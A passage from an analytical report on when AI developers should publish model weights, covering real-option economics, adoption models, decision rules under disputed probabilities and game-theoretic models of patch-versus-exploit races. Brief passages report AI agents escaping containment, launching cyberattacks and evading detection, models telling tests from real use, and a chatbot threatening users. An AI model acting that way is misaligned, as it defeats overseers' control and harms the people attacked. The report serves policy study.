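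The prediction becomes uncertain when the first choice also directly affects the later payoff. Epstein considers a firm that orders machines before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers after learning more. The number of machines affects what each worker can produce. Expecting better information leads the firm to order fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they can't. A developer that hires monitoring staff before deciding how widely to open hosted access has a similar problem. Whether expecting to learn more is a reason to hire more staff depends on how easily the developer could use automated filters instead.

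Expecting to learn more can even lead a developer to make a permanent release that it would otherwise avoid. Suppose it can publish a small model now, at a net loss of 1, before deciding whether to publish a large one. The large model would gain 10 in the good state and lose 40 in the bad state, which again has a 25% chance. If the small model is already out, other people will have built tools for it, and the large model will gain 13 in the good state instead of 10. If the developer won't learn the state before deciding on the large model, that model isn't worth publishing either way, so the developer should publish nothing. If it will learn the state by then, holding back the small model is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, while publishing it now is worth 0.75 × 13 − 1 = 8.75, so it should publish the small model now.

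Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that economists had read too much into such cases. They accept Epstein's theorem but define flexibility differently, as the range of results the decision maker can still achieve. The firm in the example has the widest range of output with few machines if workers can replace them, and with many machines if workers can't. Either way, better information moves the firm towards the more flexible choice. It also moves the developer towards the small model, which is more flexible because it raises the best result available later from 10 to 13 and leaves the developer free to withhold the large one.

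This reply is persuasive, but it makes the principle harder to use. A developer can usually tell which of its options it could reverse. But it has to work out what it could achieve later under each option to tell which is more flexible in this broader sense, and that is most of the analysis it might have used the principle to avoid. A later paper by the same economists, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), finds that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, a condition that is useful to check but close to assuming the answer.

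Narain and colleagues accept that the effect can fail in two situations, which they consider unusual. The first is when the payoff has more than one peak, so that a middle option can be worse than the options on either side. They think this is rare in economics, but it may be common in the release of weights. A single leaked copy can give attackers most of what they want, while many of the benefits come only with wide and legal use. A half-open release could then be worse than either extreme. The effect can still hold in such cases, but the developer can't assume that it will.

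The other situation is when the decision maker can't easily make up for a bad period with a good one. Better information raises the expected value of the future, so someone who wants a steady income may save less for it. In simulations, Narain and colleagues found that this failure came from the desire for steadiness, not from dislike of risk. The two-period example ignores the issue because it adds the earnings from both periods together. A startup that would run out of money if it earned 4 instead of 10 in the first period can't make up for that by earning 12.5 later.

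Waiting can also do permanent damage. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, studied a government that can pay to cut emissions of a long-lasting pollutant. Acting too early wastes money that it can't recover, and acting too late leaves pollution that it can't remove. When uncertainty about the amount of pollution is small, these two risks favor opposite choices and there is no simple irreversibility effect. When uncertainty is large enough, the government should cut emissions at once. A developer that holds back a model is in a similar position if a defender-first window is about to close.

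### When only a release provides the information

In the examples so far, the developer learns by letting time pass. Sometimes it can learn only by acting, as an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. Economists call this dependent learning. Attanasi and Montesano report that earlier work by Freeman and by Miller and Lad found that a planner deciding whether to develop an area in this case should develop at least a small part of it. In Attanasi and Montesano's own model, the chance of learning rises with the amount developed. They define testing value as the gain from being able to learn this way, on top of whatever the planner would learn by waiting.

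To see how this works for a release, divide the model in the two-period example into ten equally useful specialist models, each with a tenth of the benefits and harms. The developer can open any share d of them in the first period, and its chance of learning the state is also d. Its expected payoffs are:

- in the first period, 10d + 4(1 − d) = 4 + 6d;
- in the second period, if it learns the state, 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (4 − 34d) = 8.5 − 8.5d;
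- in the second period, if it doesn't, 4 − 4d, because it keeps the remaining models hosted and the open ones are worth nothing on average.

Weighting the second-period payoffs by their chances, d and 1 − d, gives a total of

8 + 6.5d − 4.5d².

Opening none of the ten models is worth 8, opening all of them is worth 10, and the best choice, opening seven, is worth about 10.35. If the developer could not learn anything from a release, it would open all ten, so in this case being able to learn makes it more cautious.

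Testing can also make a developer less cautious. Suppose time alone gives a 60% chance of learning the state, and opening a share d of the models adds 0.4d to that chance. If releases gave the developer no information, it should open no models in the first period, for an expected value of 10.7. Because releases do give it information, it should open three, for about 10.87. Attanasi and Montesano find in their model that testing reduces preservation when waiting would otherwise be best and increases it when full development would otherwise be best.

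The case for a partial release is strongest when a small release reveals a lot. If opening one of the ten models were certain to reveal the state, doing so would be worth 12.25, nearly as much as learning the state for free. But developers may learn less from real releases. A developer can't confine open weights to a tenth of the public. It can open a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but a small model may be harmless even if the large one is not. And once people run the weights on their own machines, the developer can't see most of what they do, so it may be slow to learn of harm even after a full release.

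A hosted trial lets a developer test a model without permanently releasing its weights. If the trial would reveal what the developer needs to know as reliably as a release would, there is no reason to release any weights just to learn it. Releasing weights is therefore useful as a test only for what a hosted trial can't show, such as what people would do with the model after retraining it to remove its safeguards.

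### Economic models of AI

Economists have reached different conclusions about how quickly society should adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for gradual adoption. In their model, every sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors using it can never switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to its productivity. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely a disaster seems. A planner should adopt the technology in a given sector once

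extra output now > (yearly chance of a disaster) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (total future loss if stuck).

In their numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it does, half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and they suffer damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new technology should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

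A faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption because the damage it could do grows with it. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its current annual size. If the loss grows by 3.8%, that figure rises to 500. Faster growth doesn't always slow adoption, however. Their formula implies that the least dangerous sectors should start adopting the technology after about 9 years if it is the faster-growing one and 18 if it is the slower one. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth always favours more adoption.

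The result for the most dangerous sectors depends on the assumption that they stay stuck forever. If each stuck sector instead had a 10% chance of escaping every year after a disaster, it would stay stuck for ten years on average. With the other numbers unchanged, the formula then brings full adoption forward to about 18 years with the slower technology and under 10 with the faster one, so the faster technology spreads sooner. Anyone using the model to argue for decades of delay therefore has to show that the harm would be close to permanent. Copies of published weights may well last that long, but the damage they do could fade as defences improve or better models replace them.

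The model also assumes that a planner can choose which sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors may adopt freely and high-risk ones must wait until a set date. This could help because private firms bear only part of the damage and so adopt too early. A developer that hosts its model could enforce something similar by refusing certain uses, but one that publishes the weights can't, because the model becomes available to every sector at once.

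Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, finds a similar effect of rapid progress for a different reason. In this model, a company can install an AI system, run a pilot or wait. Expecting better AI soon can make installing a system now less attractive, because an installed system may get only part of the later improvement. A pilot is better than waiting when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, considers only the company's profits, so harm to others is not a reason for delay in this model.

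In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about harm at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. They justify this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave learning through early adoption to future work. Gans (2024) models that case in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In this two-period model, people can discover harm early only if they use AI, and wider use makes early discovery more likely. Gans calls this learning by doing, and calls the alternative lab learning.

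Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, would cause harm of 3 per period if it is harmful, and has a probability μ of being harmful. A planner who cannot learn whether it is harmful should adopt it only if μ is below 1/3. Now suppose that full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful after one period, and that the planner can reverse it. Ignoring discounting, adoption is worth 1 − 3μ in the first period and 1 − μ in the second, because the planner continues only if AI is harmless. The total is positive if μ is below 1/2. When μ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the planner should therefore accept an expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is harmful.

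If adoption is irreversible, learning has opposite effects on two kinds of planner. The optimist would adopt AI even without any chance to learn, and the pessimist would not. Gans compares the amount each should adopt in the first period with what that planner would adopt without learning:

| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | More | Optimist: less; pessimist: more, if not too pessimistic |
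| Lab learning | No change | Optimist: less; pessimist: no change |

With the same benefit and harm, an optimist who sees a 25% chance of harm should adopt 75% of the technology at first, instead of all of it. A pessimist who sees a 35% chance should adopt about 46%, instead of none. The value of testing produced the same pattern in the example of the ten models. These figures follow from the payoffs in the model. Some of the solved formulas in the 2024 version contain small algebra mistakes.

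Gans also finds that better defences reduce the harm risked by learning from adoption, but make what is learned less valuable because there is less harm to avoid. A planner who invests more in defences has less reason to speed up adoption in order to learn when there is learning by doing and adoption is reversible, and less reason to delay when there is lab learning and adoption is irreversible.

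The kind of learning a developer needs depends on what it doesn't know. The tests that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards were simulations, so in principle someone could have run them before Z.AI published the weights. The chance to learn from such lab tests is a reason to wait. Laboratory tests can't measure how many criminals will bother to use a model or how quickly thousands of companies will install patches. Gans similarly argues that when a technology changes people's behaviour, laboratory tests may detect its direct effects but miss how people adapt. Answering such questions may require some real use, though hosted access could often provide it without making the choice permanent.

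The developer may also control what everyone else learns. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models an AI company that can make cheap, reversible improvements ("patches") or expensive changes that are harder to reverse ("pivots"), such as moving to a new base model. The company also chooses how often to publish noisy evidence about performance and safety. Because patches and pivots differ in cost and reversibility, the company in the model follows a "release ladder", on which it waits, makes a patch or a pivot when its technical position crosses a threshold, and then waits again. Because it controls publication, it goes quiet just before a major step.

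The company in Buhai's model maximises its own value, and the model contains no measure of harm to the public. It can help explain when companies release AI models, but a regulator can't use it to work out how long they ought to wait. The quiet periods are still relevant to the value of waiting, because less new evidence would become public just before the decision that is hardest to reverse. Buhai proposes to test this prediction with release notes and published evaluations. If it is right, a regulator that wants to learn before a major release can't rely on what the company chooses to publish, and may need to require testing.

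In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) have the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited experiment. After an experiment, the regulator either allows full release or withdraws the system. The option to withdraw fits hosted access much better than open weights. Guerreiro et al. prefer this two-stage policy to a tax equal to the expected harm, because developers and the regulator may disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe what developers really expect.

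## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

The case for waiting in the two-period example depended on a 25% chance that open weights would prove dangerous. Nobody can look that number up, and the developer, its rivals and the regulator may each estimate it differently. Economists speak of risk when people know or agree on the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and of uncertainty when they don't. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is about cases in which people can describe the bad outcomes but can't assign a probability to each. Sunstein notes that some people see AI catastrophe this way.

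Many economists doubt that such cases exist, because anyone who chooses consistently, in the sense of Savage's theory, acts as if they had probabilities. Even if they are right, each person has their own probabilities, and the theory doesn't determine whose a group should use.

### Agreeing on the parts but not on the whole

Interactions make disagreement more likely. In an earlier example, a release was worth 10 unless the model was dangerous and defenders patched slowly, in which case it lost 26. Suppose every expert agrees that each condition has a 50% chance. If the two are independent, both hold 25% of the time and the release is worth 1. But they may be linked, perhaps because dangerous models mostly find flaws in old software, which is the slowest to get patched. If they always occur together, the release is worth −8, and if they never do, it is worth 10. The release breaks even when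 the chance of both is about 28%, so experts who agree on the probability of each condition can still disagree about whether to release.

The dispute is about how often the effects coincide, so more data on each effect alone won't settle it. Combinations also far outnumber individual effects, and a new model creates some that nobody has observed.

### Three rules, two answers

Suppose a rival is certain to publish a comparable model before the second period. Everyone accepts the 25% chance of the bad state, but they disagree about whether the two models' harms overlap, add or compound. The payoffs below, calculated from the earlier formulas, are differences from 10, the value of publishing now when no rival releases.

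| | Overlap | Add | Compound | Worst result | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Wait | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 3.0 |

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that option is waiting, which never yields less than 2.5. An analyst who uses this rule assumes that they have listed every case that matters and that the likelihoods of those cases deserve no weight. Waiting would still be the maximin choice if releasing were worth 1,000 when harms overlap.

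Minimax regret favours releasing now. Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a given case and what the best option would have yielded. The largest regret from releasing is 5, when harms compound, and the largest from waiting is 6, when they overlap. This rule counts a missed gain as heavily as an equal loss. Its recommendation also depends on which other options are available. Suppose the developer could instead scrap the model and spend the money on defence, for payoffs of −10, 0 and 5. All three rules reject that option, but adding it raises the largest regret from releasing to 7.5 while the largest from waiting stays at 6, so minimax regret now favours waiting.

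Giving the cases equal weights favours waiting, by 3.0 to 2.5. This assumes that someone with no reason to think one case more likely than another should treat them as equally likely. But the result depends on how the analyst divides up the cases. If the analyst lists overlap twice, once for models that attract the same users and once for models that find the same flaws, equal weights favour releasing, by about 4.4 to 3.3.

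*Deep uncertainty and incommensurability general cautions about precaution* (Stewart, 2025) classes both maximin and minimax regret as conservative rules, but they disagree here, so a developer could easily pick whichever one supports what it already wanted to do. It is more informative to ask how likely overlap would have to be to change the decision. Waiting has the higher expected value if that chance is below 29%, and releasing does if it is above 45%, however the remaining probability is split between adding and compounding. Experts therefore don't have to agree on a number, as long as their estimates are all below 29% or all above 45%.

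The result also depends on which probabilities people dispute. Minimax regret favoured releasing only because the developer trusted the 25%. If people reject that probability as well, the analyst has to consider the bad state by itself. If harms compound in that state, releasing now earns 12 more than waiting but causes 50 in harm, so its regret is 38. The largest regret from waiting is still 6, so minimax regret switches to waiting.

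### Testing a policy against many futures

Robust decision making is a method for finding policies that work across many plausible futures, without first settling the probabilities. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes using computers to stress-test strategies over those futures instead of trying to predict the right one. The analyst lists the possible policies, the uncertain quantities and what would count as failure, then calculates how each policy performs under many combinations of those quantities. The next step is scenario discovery, which *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes as looking for the combinations of inputs under which a policy fails to meet its requirements. The analyst then revises the policy to deal with those conditions and tests it again.

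In the release example, there are 16 possible futures if the chance of the bad state is 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% and the harm that the developer's own release adds in that state is 0, 20, 40 or 60. Publishing now does worse than waiting only in the six where both the chance is at least 20% and the added harm is at least 40.

Waiting does worse than publishing in the other ten futures, by up to 6, because hosting for a whole period is expensive. So the developer might revise that policy by paying for tests that reveal the state a third of the way through the first period. Ignoring the cost of the tests, waiting for them does worse than publishing now in only five futures, by at most 2. In the next round, the developer would examine what happens if the tests are late or miss the danger.

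RAND, the US research institute where Lempert and colleagues developed the method, has applied it to AI policy, though not to releases. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) built an economic model and used it to test 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of scenarios, which varied the speed of automation, the gains in productivity and how far tasks depend on one another. The model distinguishes automation that replaces human workers from improvements to work that machines already do. All the best packages strongly encouraged such improvements, whether the goal was growth or limiting inequality. Whether to encourage the replacement of workers as well depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how fast automation spreads without encouragement, so a government would need to find out both.

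All those scenarios share one set of equations, so the finding is robust to different numbers but not to a mistake in those equations. Sytsma also measures robustness by the share of scenarios in which a package achieves the desired result. That score depends on which futures the analyst included. In the small example, publishing now fails in six of the 16 futures, but concluding that it has a 38% chance of failing would again give every future equal weight.

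Users of the method often follow a norm called robust satisficing, which favours a policy that does well enough in a wide range of futures over one that does best in a few. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, draw on decision theory and voting theory to choose between versions of this norm. Which policy it favours can depend on what counts as well enough. In the table, if a payoff of 0 is enough, waiting does well enough in all three cases and releasing does in two. If the payoff must be at least 5, waiting never does well enough and releasing does in one case.

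A policy is easier to make robust if people can revise it after it starts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early and scale up their response, and making rules that adapt quickly as conditions change. Hosted access fits this advice better than open weights do.

### The case for precaution

The precautionary principle comes in mild and strong versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty about serious or irreversible damage is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures. Few people would object to this mild version, partly because it doesn't settle which measures are cost-effective. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) describes a strong version, which puts the burden of proof on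 whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

The argument for precaution is most persuasive when the possible harm is catastrophic and permanent. Suppose delaying a release does 6 units of harm and a catastrophe would do 60,000. Delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. If one expert estimates the reduction at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, they disagree about whether to delay. Averaging their estimates gives about 1 in 200, which favors delay almost entirely because of the more worried expert's estimate. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues for maximin in such situations, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. It argues that regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting to regulate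 until someone can quantify the costs and benefits, and it treats AI as a prime example.

Sunstein objects that the strong principle forbids everything, including inaction, because every course creates some risk. Maximin has the same problem until someone settles the list of cases. For example, the table could include a fourth case, in which attackers use the rival's model and defenders could have stopped them with the developer's open weights. If waiting is worth −5 there and releasing is worth 3, the worst result is −5 for waiting and −2.5 for releasing, so maximin favours releasing. People who disagree about AI will also disagree about whether to include such a case.

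*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a more general case against both maximin and expected values. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper basis, since there is no record of similar past events, as there is for car accidents, and no precise model, as there is for poker. The effects of restrictions are just as uncertain, including whether they would raise or lower risk. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might prevent some misuse, but it also makes many applications depend on the same model and share its weaknesses, and lets fewer outsiders do safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. Examples are early warning systems and helping defenders adopt AI.

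Withholding can also have lasting economic costs. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a world of AI tools that assist people with one of autonomous agents. It finds that forgoing the agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. That estimate is for giving up a whole kind of technology for two decades, so it is a poor guide to the cost of hosting one model for six months before publishing it. At a discount rate of 4% and ignoring growth, all future output is worth 25 years of GDP, so even the two-decade delay would be justified if it removed a 5% to 11% chance of a catastrophe that destroyed all that output. People disagree about whether the chance is anywhere near that high.

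In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions gain little time, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To gain more, governments would have to control open weights and perhaps hosted access, and they might keep that power for the next technology too. The US government once imposed export controls on encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

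This is a good argument against containing a capability indefinitely, but it is weaker against a short delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. The point about months also assumes that the harms of open and closed models overlap. They would rather invest in society's ability to withstand attacks. That depends on governments, which they say have done little so far, so a developer choosing today has to consider the defences that exist.

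### Acting before the evidence is in

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to arrive. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The evidence is likely to stay thin because tests before release don't reliably predict what happens in real use, models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and companies don't disclose much of what they know. The report recommends no particular policy, and its writers included people from both sides of the argument, among them Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper.

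People who want more evidence before regulating mostly worry about rules that are costly and hard to undo. Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understand the marginal risk of AI compared with existing computer systems. The worry about rules that are hard to undo applies the irreversibility argument to laws instead of models, and it has some force because laws are often hard to repeal. But a regulator who waits also loses some options, because developers keep releasing models in the meantime and the regulator can't recall published weights once the evidence arrives.

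Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased towards finding no problem. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them have taken money from the industry. A good record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. A shuttle with a 10% chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row 39% of the time. A run of harmless releases is similarly weak evidence about a rare disaster, and weaker still if each new model can combine with more models already released.

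How much evidence the regulator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the table, waiting makes the outcome worse by 6 if the harms overlap and better by 2.5 if they add. If those are the only two possibilities, the regulator should require waiting once it is 71% sure that the harms add. It would allow too many releases if it insisted on 95% certainty, and block too many if it acted on a 20% suspicion. If the two possibilities are instead that the harms overlap or compound, it needs to be only 55% sure that they compound.

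Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about process, such as requirements to register models or report incidents. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. When they surveyed six countries and the EU in February 2025, none fully required independent risk assessments. Narayanan and Kapoor also want incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection, so the two camps largely agree on this point.

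Restricting releases remains disputed, and events in 2026 made the dispute more urgent. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio, who chairs the safety report, said that AI was advancing much faster than ways of managing its risks. In September, he called for immediate action, citing AI agents that had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and tried to evade detection (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). These incidents are strong evidence that companies can lose control of agents they run themselves, but much weaker evidence about how much harm one more set of open weights would add, which also depends on what is already available.

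Requiring tests before a release falls between the two kinds of rule. Casper and colleagues argue that rules about procedure impose little burden, which is surely true of registering a model. A mandatory test that delays a release for months imposes a much larger burden. In the two-period example without a rival, such a delay was worthwhile only if the chance of learning the state in time was above 44%.

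## Models in which attackers, defenders and rivals respond to a release

So far, this report has treated attackers, defenders and rivals as fixed numbers, such as the chance that a rival releases first, but real ones change their behavior in response to others. Attackers may hurry if they expect defenders to patch a flaw soon, and a developer may release early because it expects a rival to. Several formal models now include such responses, building on older work about when to publish a single software flaw.

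### How long to keep a flaw secret

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor first and the public later. Publishing the flaw warns users, but it also shows attackers where to look. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. In the model, the vendor usually patches later than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the secret period so that the vendor patches sooner.

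An invented example shows why the best period is neither zero nor endless. Suppose that patching within t weeks costs the vendor 100/t, because haste is expensive. Attacks cost 1 a week while the flaw is secret and 10 a week if it is public and unpatched, and the vendor bears only a quarter of those losses. The vendor then chooses the patch date that is cheapest for itself:

| Publication | Patch arrives | Cost of patching | Losses from attacks | Total |
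|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 6.3 weeks | 16 | 63 | 79 |
| After 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Never | 20 weeks | 5 | 20 | 25 |

With a ten-week deadline, the vendor patches on the last day. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, which used records from a US vulnerability coordination centre and a security website, provides some evidence that disclosure speeds up patches in practice. The usual industry deadline is now 90 days.

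The deadline helps less if attackers can find the flaw themselves. If AI tools raise the weekly losses a secret flaw causes from 1 to 8, the total cost without a deadline becomes 71, and the best deadline reduces it only to 66. Secrecy no longer protects users much, so the threat of ending it has less effect on the vendor.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that AI agents can already find the same flaw independently and cheaply, and that the time attackers need to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. They start from a result in Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for unknown flaws costs the attacker little. As that cost approaches zero, they argue, the attacker will strike with or without disclosure, and defenders' only remaining head start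 is a better AI model, so the decision that matters becomes the model developer's.

### A race between patch and exploit

Landolt and colleagues model that decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the others respond to it. The developer moves first by choosing a defender-first window of up to 48 weeks. The defender gets the new model immediately, while the attacker has to use the previous generation until the window closes. A window of zero weeks is a public release. The developer can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous generation for all 48 weeks.

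The defender and the attacker then race to patch or exploit a small number of flaws, each taking one action per week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on which AI model that side is using, and a side that fails can try again the next week. Once the attacker has a working exploit, each week of using it does 1 unit of damage, less the share of users who have installed the patch. Installation takes nine weeks, in line with an industry figure of 63 days for the average repair.

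Landolt and colleagues solve the game backward one week at a time, starting with the last week and working out each side's best move in every possible situation. This gives the defender's expected welfare for every window. The developer picks the window where that welfare, minus a penalty for each week of delay, is highest.

Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success, so Landolt and colleagues estimated them with a panel of language models. They gave GPT-5.1 five roles, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and showed each one the same benchmark results and developers' reports. Each role then estimated the chances for five AI models. The average estimates for three of them were:

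| Weekly chance of success | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 7% | 22% | 31% |
| Writing an exploit | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Turning a patch into an exploit | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| Writing a patch | 9% | 24% | 31% |
| Testing a patch | 12% | 29% | 37% |

When both sides always have the same model, better models hardly help the defender. Moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the defender's welfare only from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks become more frequent. (Welfare is negative because it mostly counts damage.) If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level they share.

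They explain this by the defender's longer list of steps. That is only part of the reason, because the panel also thought that AI had improved more at attack than at defence. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold and the chance of writing a patch about threefold. For a single flaw, the table implies these average times:

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Patch shipped | Exploit ready |
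|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 35 weeks | 39 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

The defender is slightly ahead with the oldest model, falls behind when both sides have the newest, and regains the lead with a head start.

With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. It improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release, and the gain is 3.75 when the attacker is set at the older model's level. Landolt and colleagues redrew the panel's estimates at random 150 times for each of four successive releases. A window of some length was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the release, and the share was highest for Mythos Preview.

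Those percentages may make the result look more reliable than it is. Ignoring the downsides of delay, a longer window can only help, because the defender gets the new model immediately however long the window is. The useful result is therefore the size of the benefit, which depends on the panel's ratings. One language model played all five roles on the panel, so the ratings probably share its errors. The random draws varied each ability separately, so they did not test what happens if the panel overrated all of them.

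The length of the window is even more sensitive to the model's assumptions. With one flaw instead of two, the median best window for Mythos Preview falls from 24 weeks to 12. It also depends on the cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure. They set it at 0.05 a week, within the range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. They present the result as support for giving defenders early access, not as a precise number of days.

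The model is more informative about how abilities interact. Landolt and colleagues varied one ability at a time from many starting points. Each ability's effect depended on the other abilities, so it varied across starting points by about as much as its average size. For example, better exploit writing matters less if defenders have already shipped a patch and most users have installed it. Patching also gives attackers some help, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. With one flaw, at most 21% of the attacker's exploits come from this comparison, but with two the share can reach 54%, because the attacker can work on one flaw while the defender patches the other.

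### When attackers have other sources

This game assumes that the attacker can't get a comparable model anywhere else during the window. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) instead starts from the concern that a government agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's model, while a small hospital has to wait. Restriction could then delay defenders more than the attackers it targets.

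Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access, which is hosted or limited to approved users;
- a defender-first window, followed by open weights with safeguards;
- open weights with safeguards, immediately;
- open weights with minimal restrictions, immediately.

When access to a model is restricted, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a constant rate λ_S, and defenders at a rate λ_D. For illustration, Commey assumes baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, mostly depend on public access.

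Restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders whenever λ_S is greater than λ_D. That alone doesn't make release better, because release also helps opportunists. At the baseline, immediate release raises the chance of having the capability a year from now by 39 percentage points for sophisticated attackers, 50 for defenders, and possibly close to 100 for opportunists.

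Harm in Commey's main model depends on the gap between attackers' and defenders' capability, and it is convex, so a wide gap is disproportionately harmful. The baseline values give the following harm per year under controlled access, before counting opportunists:

| | Attackers have no substitute | Attackers have a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders have no substitute | 0.46 | 1.24 |
| Defenders have a substitute | 0.12 | 0.49 |

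Attackers' access to a substitute adds 0.78 to the harm if defenders don't have one, but only 0.37 if they do. The effects of attackers' and defenders' access are therefore not separable.

For a simpler version of the model in which harm is linear, Commey derives a threshold above which open release beats controlled access. Let H be the total harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from today onwards, and let G be the net value of everything else that release does, including its benefits, its help to defenders, misuse by opportunists and irreversible losses. Attackers who find substitutes at rate λ_S will do some of H anyway. If ρ is the discount rate, the rate at which the future counts for less, release adds only H·ρ/(λ_S + ρ) of that harm. Release is therefore better when

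λ_S > ρ · (H/G − 1).

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, an H of 100 and a G of 40, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so release is better if attackers would wait less than about 23 months on average for a substitute. If G is only 10, release is better only if the average wait would be less than four months. If G is negative, perhaps because opportunists would do a lot of harm, no threshold exists and controlled access is always better. If G is greater than H, release is better even if attackers would never find a substitute.

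The threshold depends heavily on the discount rate. It falls from 0.525 to 0.06 if H and G stay the same and the rate is 4% a year, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model of AI adoption. Withholding only delays these attackers, so a planner who cares nearly as much about later harm as about harm today gains little from it. Commey's rate therefore favours restriction, and none of the sensitivity tests vary it.

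### How often each policy wins

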